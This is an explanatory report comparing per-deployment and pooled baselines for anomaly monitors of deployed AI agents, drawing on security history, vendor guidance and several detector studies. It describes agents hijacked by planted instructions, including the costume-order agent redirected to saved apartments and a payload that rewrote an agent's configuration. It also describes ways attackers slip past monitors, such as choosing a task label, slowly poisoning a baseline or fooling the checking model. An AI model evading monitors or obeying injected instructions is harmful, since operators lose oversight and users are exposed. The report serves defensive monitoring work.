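# Per-deployment and pooled baselines for detecting anomalies in deployed AI systems

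## What a baseline is and where the choice lies

Many companies now run AI systems as agents. A language model receives a request, calls tools such as a mail client, a database or a payment service, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or hands over to a person. The operator needs some way to notice when the system starts behaving oddly, whether because an attacker has hijacked it or because an update has broken something. One way is anomaly detection, in which the operator builds a baseline, a model of how the system normally behaves, and software flags departures from it.

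A deployment is one AI system in one setting, with its own instructions, tools, users and logs. The same language model may answer a bank's customers in one deployment and repair code in another. A baseline can come from one deployment's history, the pooled histories of many, or a mixture of the two. Researchers have made few direct comparisons of these options on AI systems, so the argument rests largely on statistics and older work in computer security.

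That older work goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which proposed to catch break-ins by keeping statistical profiles of users' activity on a computer and flagging departures from them. Denning already faced the choice of whose data to use, since a profile could describe one user or a set of users. She saw that a user with no history would set off too many alarms, but that a system that ignored those alarms would miss a newcomer with bad intentions. She proposed that individual profiles start with wide limits that narrow as observations come in, and that the system could also compare a newcomer's activity with the profile of a group or of all users. NIDES, a later system from the research institute SRI, likewise learned what was normal for single users, groups, remote hosts and the system as a whole.

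*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts anomaly detection with signature detection, which looks for forbidden behaviour that somebody has specified in advance. Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has thought of, but it treats all unusual behaviour as suspect, and most unusual behaviour is harmless.

### From the log to the alert

Monitoring starts with an agent's logs, which *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes as semi-structured records that hooks and wrappers in the agent's software write while it runs. Some logging schemes keep prompts, responses and the inputs and results of tool calls; some add timestamps, token counts and cost, or the agent's stated plans and its permissions. The record of one session is a trace. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About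 Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents a trace as a sequence of steps, each containing a tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to the tool and the observation the tool returned.

Traces differ in length and content, so the monitor reduces each one to a set of measures. The simplest is the number of tool calls in the session. Others are the mix of tools, the share of calls that write data, and the scores a grading program gives the agent's outputs. The escalation rate, which is how often the agent hands over to a person, is meaningful only over many sessions. The most useful measures depend on the agent's job. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests counting outbound emails for a customer-support agent, and commits and executed commands for a coding agent.

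The monitor then learns what is normal. In the simplest case, it computes the mean of a quantity over past sessions and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) do this with the agent's activations, the numbers inside the neural network just before it acts. They compute the mean and standard deviation only over trusted runs, those whose outcome showed they had succeeded. They score each step of a new run by its distance from that mean, in standard deviations, and give the run the score of its least normal step.

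Restricting the baseline to trusted runs matters because a baseline learned from unfiltered logs includes whatever was already going wrong when logging began. Axelsson also notes a general weakness of anomaly detection: an attacker can gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

The next step is to set a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alert. Naagarajan and Streif set theirs at the 90th percentile of the trusted scores, accepting that the monitor will flag a tenth of good runs. Operators often use round numbers instead. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* has a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three, plus a separate detector for tool calls at three times their baseline rate.

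An alert then needs a response. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* sends performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review and security-related anomalies to immediate escalation. In Abbasi and colleagues' setting, an analyst reads the flagged session after it has ended, so a correct alert identifies a hijack too late to prevent it.

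### Whose sessions, and from which days

A per-deployment baseline uses only the logged history of the deployment being monitored. A pooled baseline is a single baseline learned from many deployments and applied to all of them. An intermediate option is to pool only a peer group of deployments with a similar role, such as all customer-support agents. Partial pooling estimates a deployment's normal behaviour as a weighted mixture of its own data and the pool's.

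Security software for human users already combines these sources. Microsoft's monitoring product, Sentinel, sets the baseline for each user or device from its own past activity and that of its peers and the whole organisation. An example query in Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* finds failed sign-ins from a country the user had never connected from and from which the user's peers rarely connect. Sentinel picks the peers from shared security groups and mailing lists, gives smaller groups more weight, and keeps the twenty closest peers. AI deployments have no mailing lists, so anyone who wants peer groups for agents must decide what makes two deployments similar.

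The period a baseline covers is a separate choice from whose data it uses, though people often confuse the two. A fixed baseline comes from one stretch of time and does not change. The monitor recomputes a rolling baseline from the most recent window of data. A third option is to use the same days in other deployments, comparing Tuesday's sessions here with Tuesday's sessions elsewhere, which requires a pool or a peer group. Otherwise, any choice of period can be combined with any choice of data source. Microsoft says Sentinel's baselines reach back between ten days and six months, both for the user and for the user's peers.

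For AI agents, AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. It recommends updating because a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous. A rolling baseline, however, can come to treat a gradual decline as normal. The argument for updating applies equally to pooled baselines, so it gives no reason to prefer a deployment's own data to data from others. The initial two to four weeks do affect whose data to use, because a new deployment is in a cold start, the period when it has too little history for its own baseline.

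The period matters most for detecting drift, which is a lasting change in a system's behaviour or inputs rather than a single odd session. A drift test compares current values of a measure with a set of past values, called the reference distribution. Someone has to choose whose values go into that set and how old they may be.

"Pooling" can also mean two operations. An operator may pool the reference data but still score each deployment's sessions separately, or may pool the monitored stream itself by tracking the average over current sessions from all deployments. Suppose each of a hundred deployments with equal traffic averages 20 tool calls per session, and one of them doubles to 40. The average over the whole stream moves only from 20 to 20.2. If that deployment is scored separately, the shift is 20 calls, even if its baseline comes from the pool. Watching the combined stream makes more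 sense for detecting a small change that reaches every deployment at once, such as one caused by an update to a shared model. From here on, "pooled baseline" means pooled reference data.

### An example in numbers

The comparison of baselines is easier to follow with figures, and the same invented ones will serve throughout. The measure is tool calls per session. The mean over the pool is 20. Inside any one deployment, sessions vary around that deployment's own average with a standard deviation of 5; the square of this, 25, is the within-deployment variance. The averages themselves differ from one deployment to another, with a standard deviation of 8.66 and so a between-deployment variance of 75. Variances of independent parts add up:

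total variance = 5² + 8.66² = 25 + 75 = 100

A session drawn at random from the whole pool therefore has a standard deviation of 10, twice that of a session inside one deployment. Three quarters of the variance comes from differences between deployments. This share is an assumption, and any comparison depends heavily on it. If the deployments were nearly identical, the share would be close to zero and a pooled baseline would hardly differ from a deployment's own.

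All these quantities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is a simplification. Real counts are whole numbers and cannot be negative, but these assumptions give about one deployment in a hundred a negative average. Real agents may also produce a few extremely long sessions, which would be almost impossible under a normal distribution.

Common thresholds can also differ widely. In the example, for a deployment that averages 20 calls, two of its own standard deviations above the mean is 30 calls and three is 35. Three times the baseline rate is 60 calls, which is eight standard deviations above the mean.

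### Rare here, or rare everywhere

Some behaviour is unusual for one deployment and routine in others. *Detection of Global Anomalies on Distributed IoT Edges with Device-to-Device Communication* (Ochiai, Nishihata et al., 2024) calls this a local anomaly, and calls behaviour that is rare on every device a global anomaly. The paper is about networks of small sensors, but the distinction also applies to AI deployments. For example, if a deployment that looks up order statuses averages 8 tool calls per session, a session with 24 calls is a local anomaly, because it is 3.2 standard deviations above that deployment's mean but only 0.4 above the pool's. A session with 60 calls is a global anomaly, because it is four standard deviations above the pool's mean, even though the pool's standard deviation is larger. The distinction also covers kinds of action. A shell command is routine for a coding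 agent but very unusual for a support agent, so there it is a local anomaly. An agent deleting its own logs is a global anomaly, because hardly any agent has a reason to do so.

Ochiai and colleagues tested what this means for training with ten simulated devices and a standard set of handwritten digits. Each device held almost only one digit, so a 2 was a local anomaly on the device that held 0s, while a picture of a shirt was a global anomaly on all of them. Detectors that trained alone flagged 18.8% of ordinary digits on average, while detectors that exchanged their learned parameters and thresholds flagged 0.83% and still caught nearly all the pictures of clothing. However, the detectors that exchanged parameters caught only about 6% of digits with a dark spot painted over part of the image, compared with about 40% for those that trained alone.

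Ochiai and colleagues treat local anomalies as legitimate in general, so their test counts every alert for a digit that was rare on one device but common on another as a false alarm. That may be right for their sensors. But the operator of a support agent would want to know if it suddenly acted like a coding agent, so counting such alerts as false alarms for AI agents would decide the comparison in favour of the pooled baseline before the test began.

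### Why most alerts are false

Three rates measure a monitor's quality, and all of them depend on knowing which sessions are true anomalies. A true anomaly here is a session in which something has gone wrong, not one that is merely unusual. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true anomalies that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are true anomalies, which is how often a person reading the alerts finds a real problem.

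Precision depends on how common true anomalies are, and Bayes' rule gives the relation:

precision = (rate × sensitivity) / (rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 sessions are true anomalies and that a monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 1,000 sessions, it flags on average 1.6 of the 2 true anomalies and 9.98 of the 998 normal sessions. Its precision is 1.6 / 11.58, or about 14%, so about six in seven alerts are false even though the monitor has high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate.

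Raising the monitor's sensitivity hardly improves its precision. Catching every anomaly would bring precision to only 17%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% at the original sensitivity would bring it to 62%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer network with two intrusions a day among a million log records. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be true.

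The rate of 2 in 1,000 is also invented, and published tests of agent monitors use much higher rates. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies make up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. When the share was 2%, one of their own detectors had a measured precision of 7.6%. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, 8.1% of runs are rogue. A language model acting as judge catches 95.4% of them with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so its precision is about 60%. If 2 in 1,000 runs were rogue, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 3%.

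We are less certain how many false alerts people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied instead on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its signals are false. If that also holds for people who review AI agents, the monitor in the example, with its false-positive rate of 1%, is already well past the point where most reviewers would read its alerts carefully.

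## The case for a baseline built from each deployment's own history

People stop reading a monitor's alerts when most of them are false, and supporters of per-deployment baselines argue that these baselines remove one large source of false alerts. The same language model behaves differently with different instructions, tools and users, so only a deployment's own record shows what is normal there. The argument also depends on most deployed agents being narrow. An agent that does one job with a dozen tools repeats itself, so its logs should soon include most of its normal behavior.

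AWS points out that an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents and an agent that writes code behave so differently that a generic threshold will produce either false alarms or missed detections. Both errors appear in the running example. With a pooled baseline and a threshold at two standard deviations, the monitor raises an alert at 40 calls. A deployment that averages 35 calls would trigger an alert in about one normal session in six, while one that averages 8 would have to make five times its usual number of calls to trigger one.

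### Each site has its own normal: the Unix experiments

The idea dates from 1996, when Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built profiles of standard Unix programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They borrowed from the immune system the principle that a defence must first recognise what belongs to the body. Their profiles used system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They chose programs with special privileges, such as the mail program sendmail, partly because these do a limited job and their behaviour changes less over time than that of human users. Building a baseline for a narrow AI agent relies on much the same assumption, that an agent with a limited job behaves consistently enough for its normal behaviour to be learned.

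Their software slid a short window along the list of system calls and recorded which call followed which, and at what distance. In their worked example, a normal run has eight calls, and comparing each call with the three after it gives 18 pairs. When one call in a new run differs, four of the 18 pairs never appeared in the normal run, a mismatch rate of 22%. For sendmail, they sent 112 test messages that produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the profile contained only about 1,500 pairs. Other programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% when scored against sendmail's profile.

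According to Forrest and colleagues, a profile of this kind is specific to a machine's architecture, software version and configuration, local policies and patterns of use. They conjectured that most computers would have their own normal profile because computers differed so much in these respects.

Two years later, some of the same researchers checked this in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998). They recorded the system calls made by the printing program lpr on 77 machines at an MIT laboratory and on one machine at the University of New Mexico. Both sites ran the same program and operating system, but their profiles shared only 141 short sequences of calls, which made up 40% of the New Mexico profile and 29% of MIT's.

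This is good evidence that normal behaviour differs between sites, but the same experiment also weakens the case for separate profiles. Hofmeyr and colleagues scored a known attack on lpr against both profiles. They found 16 abnormal sequences with the New Mexico profile, and the same 16 plus one more with MIT's. The attack was a global anomaly, so either site could have caught it using the other's profile. However, three fifths of New Mexico's normal sequences were missing from MIT's profile, so a monitor using that profile in New Mexico would probably have raised false alarms on many ordinary print jobs. The researchers did not report testing this.

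Within MIT, the profile wrongly flagged about 1 in 100 print jobs. One cause was a job from a separately administered machine with a very different configuration, so normal behavior varied even within a single laboratory. Other alerts came from real faults, such as a full disk or a missing file that probably stopped the job from printing. Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that these were not really false alarms, because an administrator would want to know about the faults.

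### What vendors recommend and ship

Two large vendors now apply the idea to AI agents. AWS's guidance, the Agentic AI Lens, recommends building a separate profile of each agent from two to four weeks of data. The profile should cover how many reasoning steps the agent takes, how often it picks each tool, how often it escalates or completes a task, and how its confidence scores are distributed. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, then calculates a band of expected values for each measure and raises an alarm when a value leaves the band.

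AWS also recommends responding to severe anomalies automatically, to stop a compromised agent within minutes. Software saves the agent's memory and open sessions for investigators, then revokes the agent's credentials and warns other systems that depend on it. But a false alarm can then take a working agent out of service, so the accuracy of the baseline matters more than it would if an alert only prompted a person to read a log.

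Microsoft ships a comparable product, Entra ID Protection, for agents that have an identity in its access-management system. The software establishes a baseline of an agent's normal activity and monitors for departures from it. Two of its six detections depend directly on that history: one flags an agent that targets resources it does not usually access, and the other flags an agent that signs in more often than usual. The remaining four use other evidence, such as failed attempts to access forbidden resources or an administrator's finding that the agent has been compromised. Microsoft describes both history-based detections in terms of the agent's usual behavior and mentions no comparison with peers, although its Sentinel product does compare human users with their peers. All six detections run offline, so they flag an agent after the fact. When an administrator marks an alert as safe, the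 system also stops flagging similar activity, which gradually adapts the monitor to that agent.

These vendor documents don't give detection rates or false-positive rates, and Microsoft doesn't give a learning period either. They show that both companies consider per-agent profiles practical, but they give no evidence that such profiles catch more than a pooled baseline would.

### TraceAegis, a detector for a single agent

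*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) provides figures and a full method for a detector that learns one agent's usual behavior from its past tool calls and checks each new trace against it. The logs come from a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools and records the input, output and order of every call. The detector does not need the agent's instructions or reasoning, which helps an operator who bought the agent from somebody else and cannot see inside it.

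One test agent directs patients to clinic departments. It fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches each department's checklist. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch those two checklists in either order. The detector has to learn that the order of the checklists can vary while the order of the earlier steps is fixed.

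The software gives each tool a level, which starts as the earliest position at which the tool appears in any past trace. The keyword tool always comes first and the triage tool always comes second. Orthopaedics comes third in some traces and psychiatry comes third in others, so both start at the third level. An algorithm adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all past traces. The software then cuts each trace into units that contain one tool from each level. The ankle patient's trace becomes two units that both begin with keywords and triage, one ending with orthopaedics and the other with psychiatry.

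A language model then reads each unit and writes a rule that links conditions to an action, for example that knee pain led to a referral to orthopaedics. The model merges rules that share the same sequence of tools, so knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for that referral. It keeps only the conditions that recur in most instances.

Each new trace gets a pass or a fail instead of a numerical score. The software cuts the trace into units and flags it if any unit has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their conditions with the learned rules. Every set of conditions has to match, but one similar item is enough for a set to match. For example, a trace fails because of its order if the agent contacts a department before triage, and because of its conditions if the order is normal but a patient with foot pain goes to the ear, nose and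 throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a simulated agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces follow an unusual sequence, for instance because a user asked the agent to search for sensitive files or because a tool's reply contained a malicious instruction. The other half follow a normal sequence but have the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic traces and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces, while DeepSeek-V3 on its own caught 77.7% and 75.7%.

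The contribution of regularity is clearest with the purchasing agent. TraceAegis caught all 150 of the agent's unfamiliar sequences with all five language models tested. For familiar sequences with wrong content, the number caught depended heavily on the model, ranging from 64 of 150 with Gemma 3 to 130 with DeepSeek-V3. An exact record of an agent's normal sequences can therefore work very well against attacks that change the sequence, but it is not enough on its own against attacks that leave the sequence unchanged.

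TraceAegis's false-positive rate is less encouraging. Its precision was 96.7% for the clinic and 93.0% for purchasing, but the published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if the test set had about as many abnormal traces as normal ones, roughly 300 of each. If so, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 normal clinic traces and 21 normal purchasing traces, or 3% and 7%. If 2 in 1,000 sessions were true anomalies, the same detection and false-positive rates would give precisions of only about 5% and 3%. The test used simulated agents with set workflows, and real agents would probably be harder to monitor.

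Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company, working through five stages in a fixed order. The company's red team, staff who attack its own systems to test them, created 140 anomalies in the path through these stages, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of them. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this trial.

In all these tests, the profile and the new traces came from the same agent, with the same tools and workflow. Liu and colleagues did not move a profile from one clinic to another, add a department, or compare the profile with one pooled from several agents. We think the results are fairly strong evidence that software can learn the habits of a narrow agent, but we can't tell from them whether learning each agent's habits separately is better than pooling.

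### The need for a clean history

A baseline built from a deployment's own history is less reliable if that history already contains attacks. Hofmeyr and colleagues could be reasonably sure that their print logs were free of the attack they were testing, because it needs 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the system never had more than 200 in a day. They acknowledge that ruling out an attack is much harder when nobody knows in advance what it looks like.

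*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty on ordinary computer networks. The system uses AI agents to investigate alerts, but the detector that raises them monitors processes, files and network connections. The detector learns a profile for each identity, meaning a process name, a file name or a network port. A neural network converts behaviour into points in a mathematical space, and each identity gets a centre and a radius that covers nearly all of its normal behaviour. The detector raises an alert when an item falls outside its own identity's radius or lies closer to another identity's centre. For example, a process called nginx, a web server, would trigger an alert if it behaved like the file-search program find.

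Such narrow profiles can greatly reduce false alarms. On one set of logs from a red-team exercise, ProvAgent's detector wrongly flagged 1,941 of about 268,000 normal items. ThreaTrace, an earlier system that ties behaviour only to broad types such as "process" or "file", wrongly flagged 252,117. However, ProvAgent's detector caught only 19 of about 70 attack items, compared with 61 for ThreaTrace. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the narrower profiles may not explain the whole reduction in false alarms.

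Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clean benign period, which is hard to secure when an operator has little history or already suspects a break-in. They suggest producing normal data in an isolated test environment, reusing profiles from similar environments, or building shared baselines among organisations that trust one another. The last two options use data from elsewhere, so even supporters of narrow profiles turn to a kind of pooling when local history is inadequate.

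### What counts as one deployment

A deployment's "own history" can refer to different units. AWS builds one profile per agent, and Microsoft builds one per agent identity. The MIT profile of lpr combined data from 77 machines, and ProvAgent's profile for nginx covers every process of that name in its logs. Many baselines described as individual are small pools, and they can have the same faults as larger ones.

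Suppose a support agent handles refunds, which take 8 tool calls on average, and complaints, which take 32. Both are equally common, and each varies with a standard deviation of 5. Across all its sessions, the agent averages 20 calls with a standard deviation of 13:

√(5² + 12²) = 13

A refund session with 32 calls is 4.8 standard deviations above the norm for refunds, but less than one above the norm for the agent as a whole. A monitor with a single baseline for this agent would miss it.

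TraceAegis offers some evidence that splitting by task helps. When Liu and colleagues turned off the step that cuts traces into units, the language model had to write rules from whole traces. In one case it merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single pattern that left out the oncology visit. Precision on the clinic agent fell from 96.7% to 65.0%, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged almost half of the normal traces. Some of that drop is specific to rules written by a language model, and precision might fall less with a simple count of tool calls.

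Operators can also split by customer, since one agent may serve several companies that use it differently. But each split leaves less data for each baseline. An agent with 200 sessions a day, ten customers and five tasks averages four sessions a day for each combination of customer and task, or 56 in two weeks, and the rarer combinations have far fewer.

Splitting also creates a security problem. If the monitor assigns sessions to tasks based on the user's request, an attacker can ask for the task whose normal behaviour best hides the attack. Labels from the operator, such as the customer's account or the page where the session started, are safer. We tentatively think an operator should begin with one baseline for each version of an agent, and split further only where the averages clearly differ, there are plenty of sessions and an attacker cannot choose the label.

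### When the agent changes

The most practical objection to per-deployment baselines is that every reconfiguration breaks them. When developers rewrite an agent's instructions, add a tool or switch to a newer model, the earlier record no longer describes the system. If the clinic opened a new department, for example, a detector such as TraceAegis would raise an alert for every patient sent there, because each would produce a unit that had never occurred before. TraceAegis would also still count behaviour that a later version should no longer show as normal, because its record of how tools relate to each other only grows as new traces come in.

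The usual reply is to tie each baseline to a logged version. The operator records the model, instructions, tools and permissions in use with every trace, and compares a session only with others from the same version. AWS recommends a weaker measure, showing anomalies next to configuration and model changes on a dashboard so that staff can trace one to the other. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues went further by rerunning their standard set of messages on each variant of the operating system and of sendmail's configuration file, which gave them a matching profile for each.

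An AI operator could do the same by running a fixed set of tasks through each new version before release. The operator can keep the old baseline if the results fit it, as they probably would after most small edits. Otherwise, the test runs supply a provisional baseline for the first days. Hofmeyr and colleagues warn that a profile built from invented tasks gives no idea of the false-positive rate in real use, because real users do things the testers never thought of. For this reason, they built their printing profiles from live use.

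Version labels do not help with changes that nobody logs. A model provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, or a new group of users may arrive with different requests. Frequent releases also cause problems, because a team that ships a new version every week will never collect two weeks of data on any one version.

Attackers can also change configurations. In the red-team trial of TraceAegis, the agent fetched a file with a hidden payload that altered the agent's local configuration, which changed the order of its tool calls. TraceAegis detected the new order because it was still comparing the agent's behavior with a baseline from before the change. A monitor that started a new baseline at every configuration change would have begun to learn the attacker's version as normal. Therefore, only a change that has gone through the operator's own release process should start a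 new baseline, and any other configuration change should itself raise an alert.

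## The case for one baseline pooled across deployments

A pooled baseline avoids the cold start because the operator can score the first session of a new or newly reconfigured deployment against everything other deployments have logged. This early scoring is useful because nobody has yet seen how the deployment's instructions and permissions work in practice.

A pooled baseline also includes more examples of rare but harmless behaviour than a baseline from one deployment. Suppose that in one session in 5,000 a tool times out and the agent harmlessly retries it many times. A deployment with 100 sessions a day has only about a one in four chance of logging such a session in its first two weeks, while a hundred such deployments would together log about 28. A monitor that uses data from only one deployment will usually raise an alert the first time such a session occurs there. Yan and colleagues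 use a library of benign behaviour to handle such alerts on ordinary computers. When their detector flags a process, an AI agent looks up harmless processes with a similar name or similar behaviour, and dismisses the alert if the difference looks like ordinary variation.

Pooling can also expose a fault that has been there from the start. Suppose a badly written tool description has made an agent repeat its calls since launch, so that it averages 45 calls per session. Its own baseline has the same mean, so nothing looks wrong. With a pooled threshold of 40 calls, about 84% of its sessions would trigger an alert. Only about one healthy deployment in 500 would average 45 calls or more, so the agent is probably worth investigating. But the pooled baseline can't show whether the agent is broken or has a harder job, and it would miss a fault in a shared model that affects every deployment.

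Finally, one baseline is easier to maintain and test. A company with 300 agents would otherwise have 300 baselines, each with its own threshold and version history. The company also needs examples of attacks to measure a monitor's sensitivity, and few companies could stage a realistic set for every agent. The drawback is that a mistake in the single baseline affects all 300 agents.

Research on forecasting provides the best reply to the objection that a threshold of 40 calls is too low for some deployments and too high for others.

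### One model need not mean one threshold

In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) consider organisations that have to forecast many series at once, such as the demand for every product in a shop. A local method fits a separate function to each series, while a global method fits one function to all of them. The same choice arises in designing a monitor that forecasts how many tool calls an agent will make and raises an alert when the actual number is far from the forecast.

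A single function can provably reproduce any set of local forecasts. A forecasting function takes the past of a series as its input. If no two series have the same past, the single function can identify each series by its past and return whatever the local function would have returned. If two series have the same past, a local method must make the same forecast for both because it has nothing else to learn from, so the single function can return that forecast. The proof does not extend to prediction problems in general, where identical inputs can have different correct answers.

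A shared monitoring model can therefore treat deployments differently by taking each one's recent history as an input. In the running example, a shared rule could average the number of calls per session over a deployment's recent sessions and raise an alert at 10 calls above that average. The margin of 10 is two within-deployment standard deviations, and the operator can estimate that standard deviation from the pool. The alert threshold would be 18 calls for a deployment that averages 8, and 45 for one that averages 35.

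However, this rule loses much of the advantage of pooling. It needs some recent sessions, so it cannot run on the first day. It would also classify the faulty agent with 45 calls as normal, because the recent history it uses already includes the fault. A shared model behaves more like a per-deployment baseline as it relies more on a deployment's own history.

If both methods can produce the same forecasts, the reason to prefer a global one is that it may be easier to learn reliably. A method that chooses from a huge set of functions can fit accidents in the past data and then do worse on new data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman put a limit on this loss. Suppose there are K independent series, each with the equivalent of N independent observations, and errors run from 0 to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data exceeds the average error on past data by less than

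√[(log C + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

Here C is the number of options the method chooses from. A global method chooses one function for all the series, so C is the number of candidate functions, however many series there are. A local method chooses a function for each series, so with three candidates for each of K series, C is 3 to the power K.

With 100 deployments, 50 effective observations each, 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.26 for the local method and 0.03 for a global method that chooses from the same 1,000 functions. Even a global method choosing from 10³⁰ functions would have a limit of only 0.09. This is why Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommend making global models more complex than local ones. They also tested the idea on standard collections of series, some from unrelated fields, and found that simple global models with about a thousandth as many parameters could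 be more accurate than local methods.

None of this guarantees that an operator will find a good shared model in their logs. The function in the proof is little more than a lookup table, and the proof gives no way to learn a useful function. It also assumes that the function uses a deployment's whole history. If a shared model uses only the last week, it gives the same forecast for two support agents that both had a quiet week, even if one of them is always busy at the end of the month. A shared model may therefore need a longer history from each deployment than a local model would.

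The limit on error applies to the average over all series. For a single series, the local method has the better guarantee when both methods choose from the same functions, and an operator may care far more about the one agent that handles payments than about the average. The limit also covers only the future of series already in the set, so it does not support using the pooled model on a new deployment. It assumes that the series are independent, but an update to a shared language model can change many deployments at once. Finally, a monitor can forecast normal behaviour accurately and still miss attacks.

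### Monitors that need no local history

An operator can also use a monitor that needs no record of past sessions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of such tools that Meta uses in production and has released as open source. One of them, the experimental AlignmentCheck, looks for agents that have started to pursue somebody else's goal, usually because a web page or document contained hidden instructions.

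After each action, the software gives a second language model the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action, including the agent's stated reasoning. The second model is instructed to judge whether the latest action serves an unintended goal. It is also instructed to let an action pass if it is related to the request or has no apparent effect, such as waiting, and to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. The model returns a description, its reasoning and a verdict of true or false.

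In one of the prompt's worked examples, the user wants a summary of news about renewable energy, so searching for recent articles is acceptable but opening the user's private notes is not. In one of Meta's test sessions, a user asks a shopping agent to order Halloween costumes. A product search result contains a planted instruction to start over and list saved apartments, and the agent follows it. AlignmentCheck flags the switch to apartments because it is unrelated to the costume order.

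AlignmentCheck works from the first session because its prompt is the same for every agent unless a developer adds examples. In Meta's own tests on simulated agents, it caught most hijacks with few false alarms when a capable model did the checking. However, two checks in one published trace took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, so checking every call in a 20-call session would add roughly 17 to 30 seconds if the agent had to wait. An attacker can also try to write text that fools both the agent and the checking model. Meta reduces this risk by withholding the tools' raw output from the checking model.

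AlignmentCheck judges an action by whether it serves what the user asked for, not by how often anyone has done the same thing before, so it is not a statistical baseline of any kind. An agent that opens private notes in every session would fail the check every time, whereas a baseline built from its own logs would come to treat this as normal. But an agent that takes 40 relevant steps to do a job that used to take 20 would probably pass. So would an agent that gives a customer a larger refund than company policy allows, if the customer asked for it and the checking model isn't shown the policy. The success of AlignmentCheck is therefore evidence for monitors that need no local history, but it is not much evidence on whether pooling logs works.

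Context still matters for such monitors. The first version of PromptGuard, another tool in Meta's set, tried to detect hijacked goals from text alone. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms without information about the user's intentions or the application's purpose. They narrowed the second version to explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, which look much the same across deployments.

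Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a monitoring product with three layers, which analyse logs after the agent has acted, without delaying it. The first layer uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second assesses those sessions and produces a written explanation of the result, and the third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. Default detectors cover misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources.

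An agent that abandons its role violates a norm, and its own instructions may be enough to show this. But identifying excessive resource use requires a standard for how much is normal. Google Cloud does not say whether the first layer learned what is normal from the customer's own agent, from many customers or from somewhere else, and mentions no learning period. The later layers analyse sessions more carefully, but only those the first layer has flagged. If the first layer learned from a broad pool, it might miss a session that is unusual only for that agent, and the later layers would never analyse it.

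### Faults that appear only in aggregate

Another reason to look across deployments is that some faults may not be visible in any single one. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) makes this argument for banks that use many AI components to decide on loans.

In their example, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin credit files, so estimates for its members are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 times the uncertainty, which is 0.65 for thin files and 0.30 for the others. Two applicants with an estimate of 0.70 then score 0.44 and 0.58. If the pass mark is 0.50, the component rejects the applicant with the thin file and accepts the other. The local check requires only that applicants with the same final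 score get the same decision, so the component passes it.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such components, which became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The difference in approval rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41, yet no component violated the local check. When a monitor tracked the overall difference and restricted the components responsible, the difference stayed at about 0.05. They describe the simulation as stylised and the intervention as idealised, since the monitor could measure the difference directly and act on it at once.

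The simulation shows that the local check was inadequate, but it doesn't show that local monitoring must fail. Every component penalises thin files, so comparing approval rates within any one component would reveal the difference, given enough applicants. Pooling adds statistical power. Suppose each component has handled 40 applicants from each group and approves about half. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is then 0.11, too large to reliably detect a true difference of 0.05. Pooling all 200 components reduces the standard error to 0.008, which makes the same difference easy to detect.

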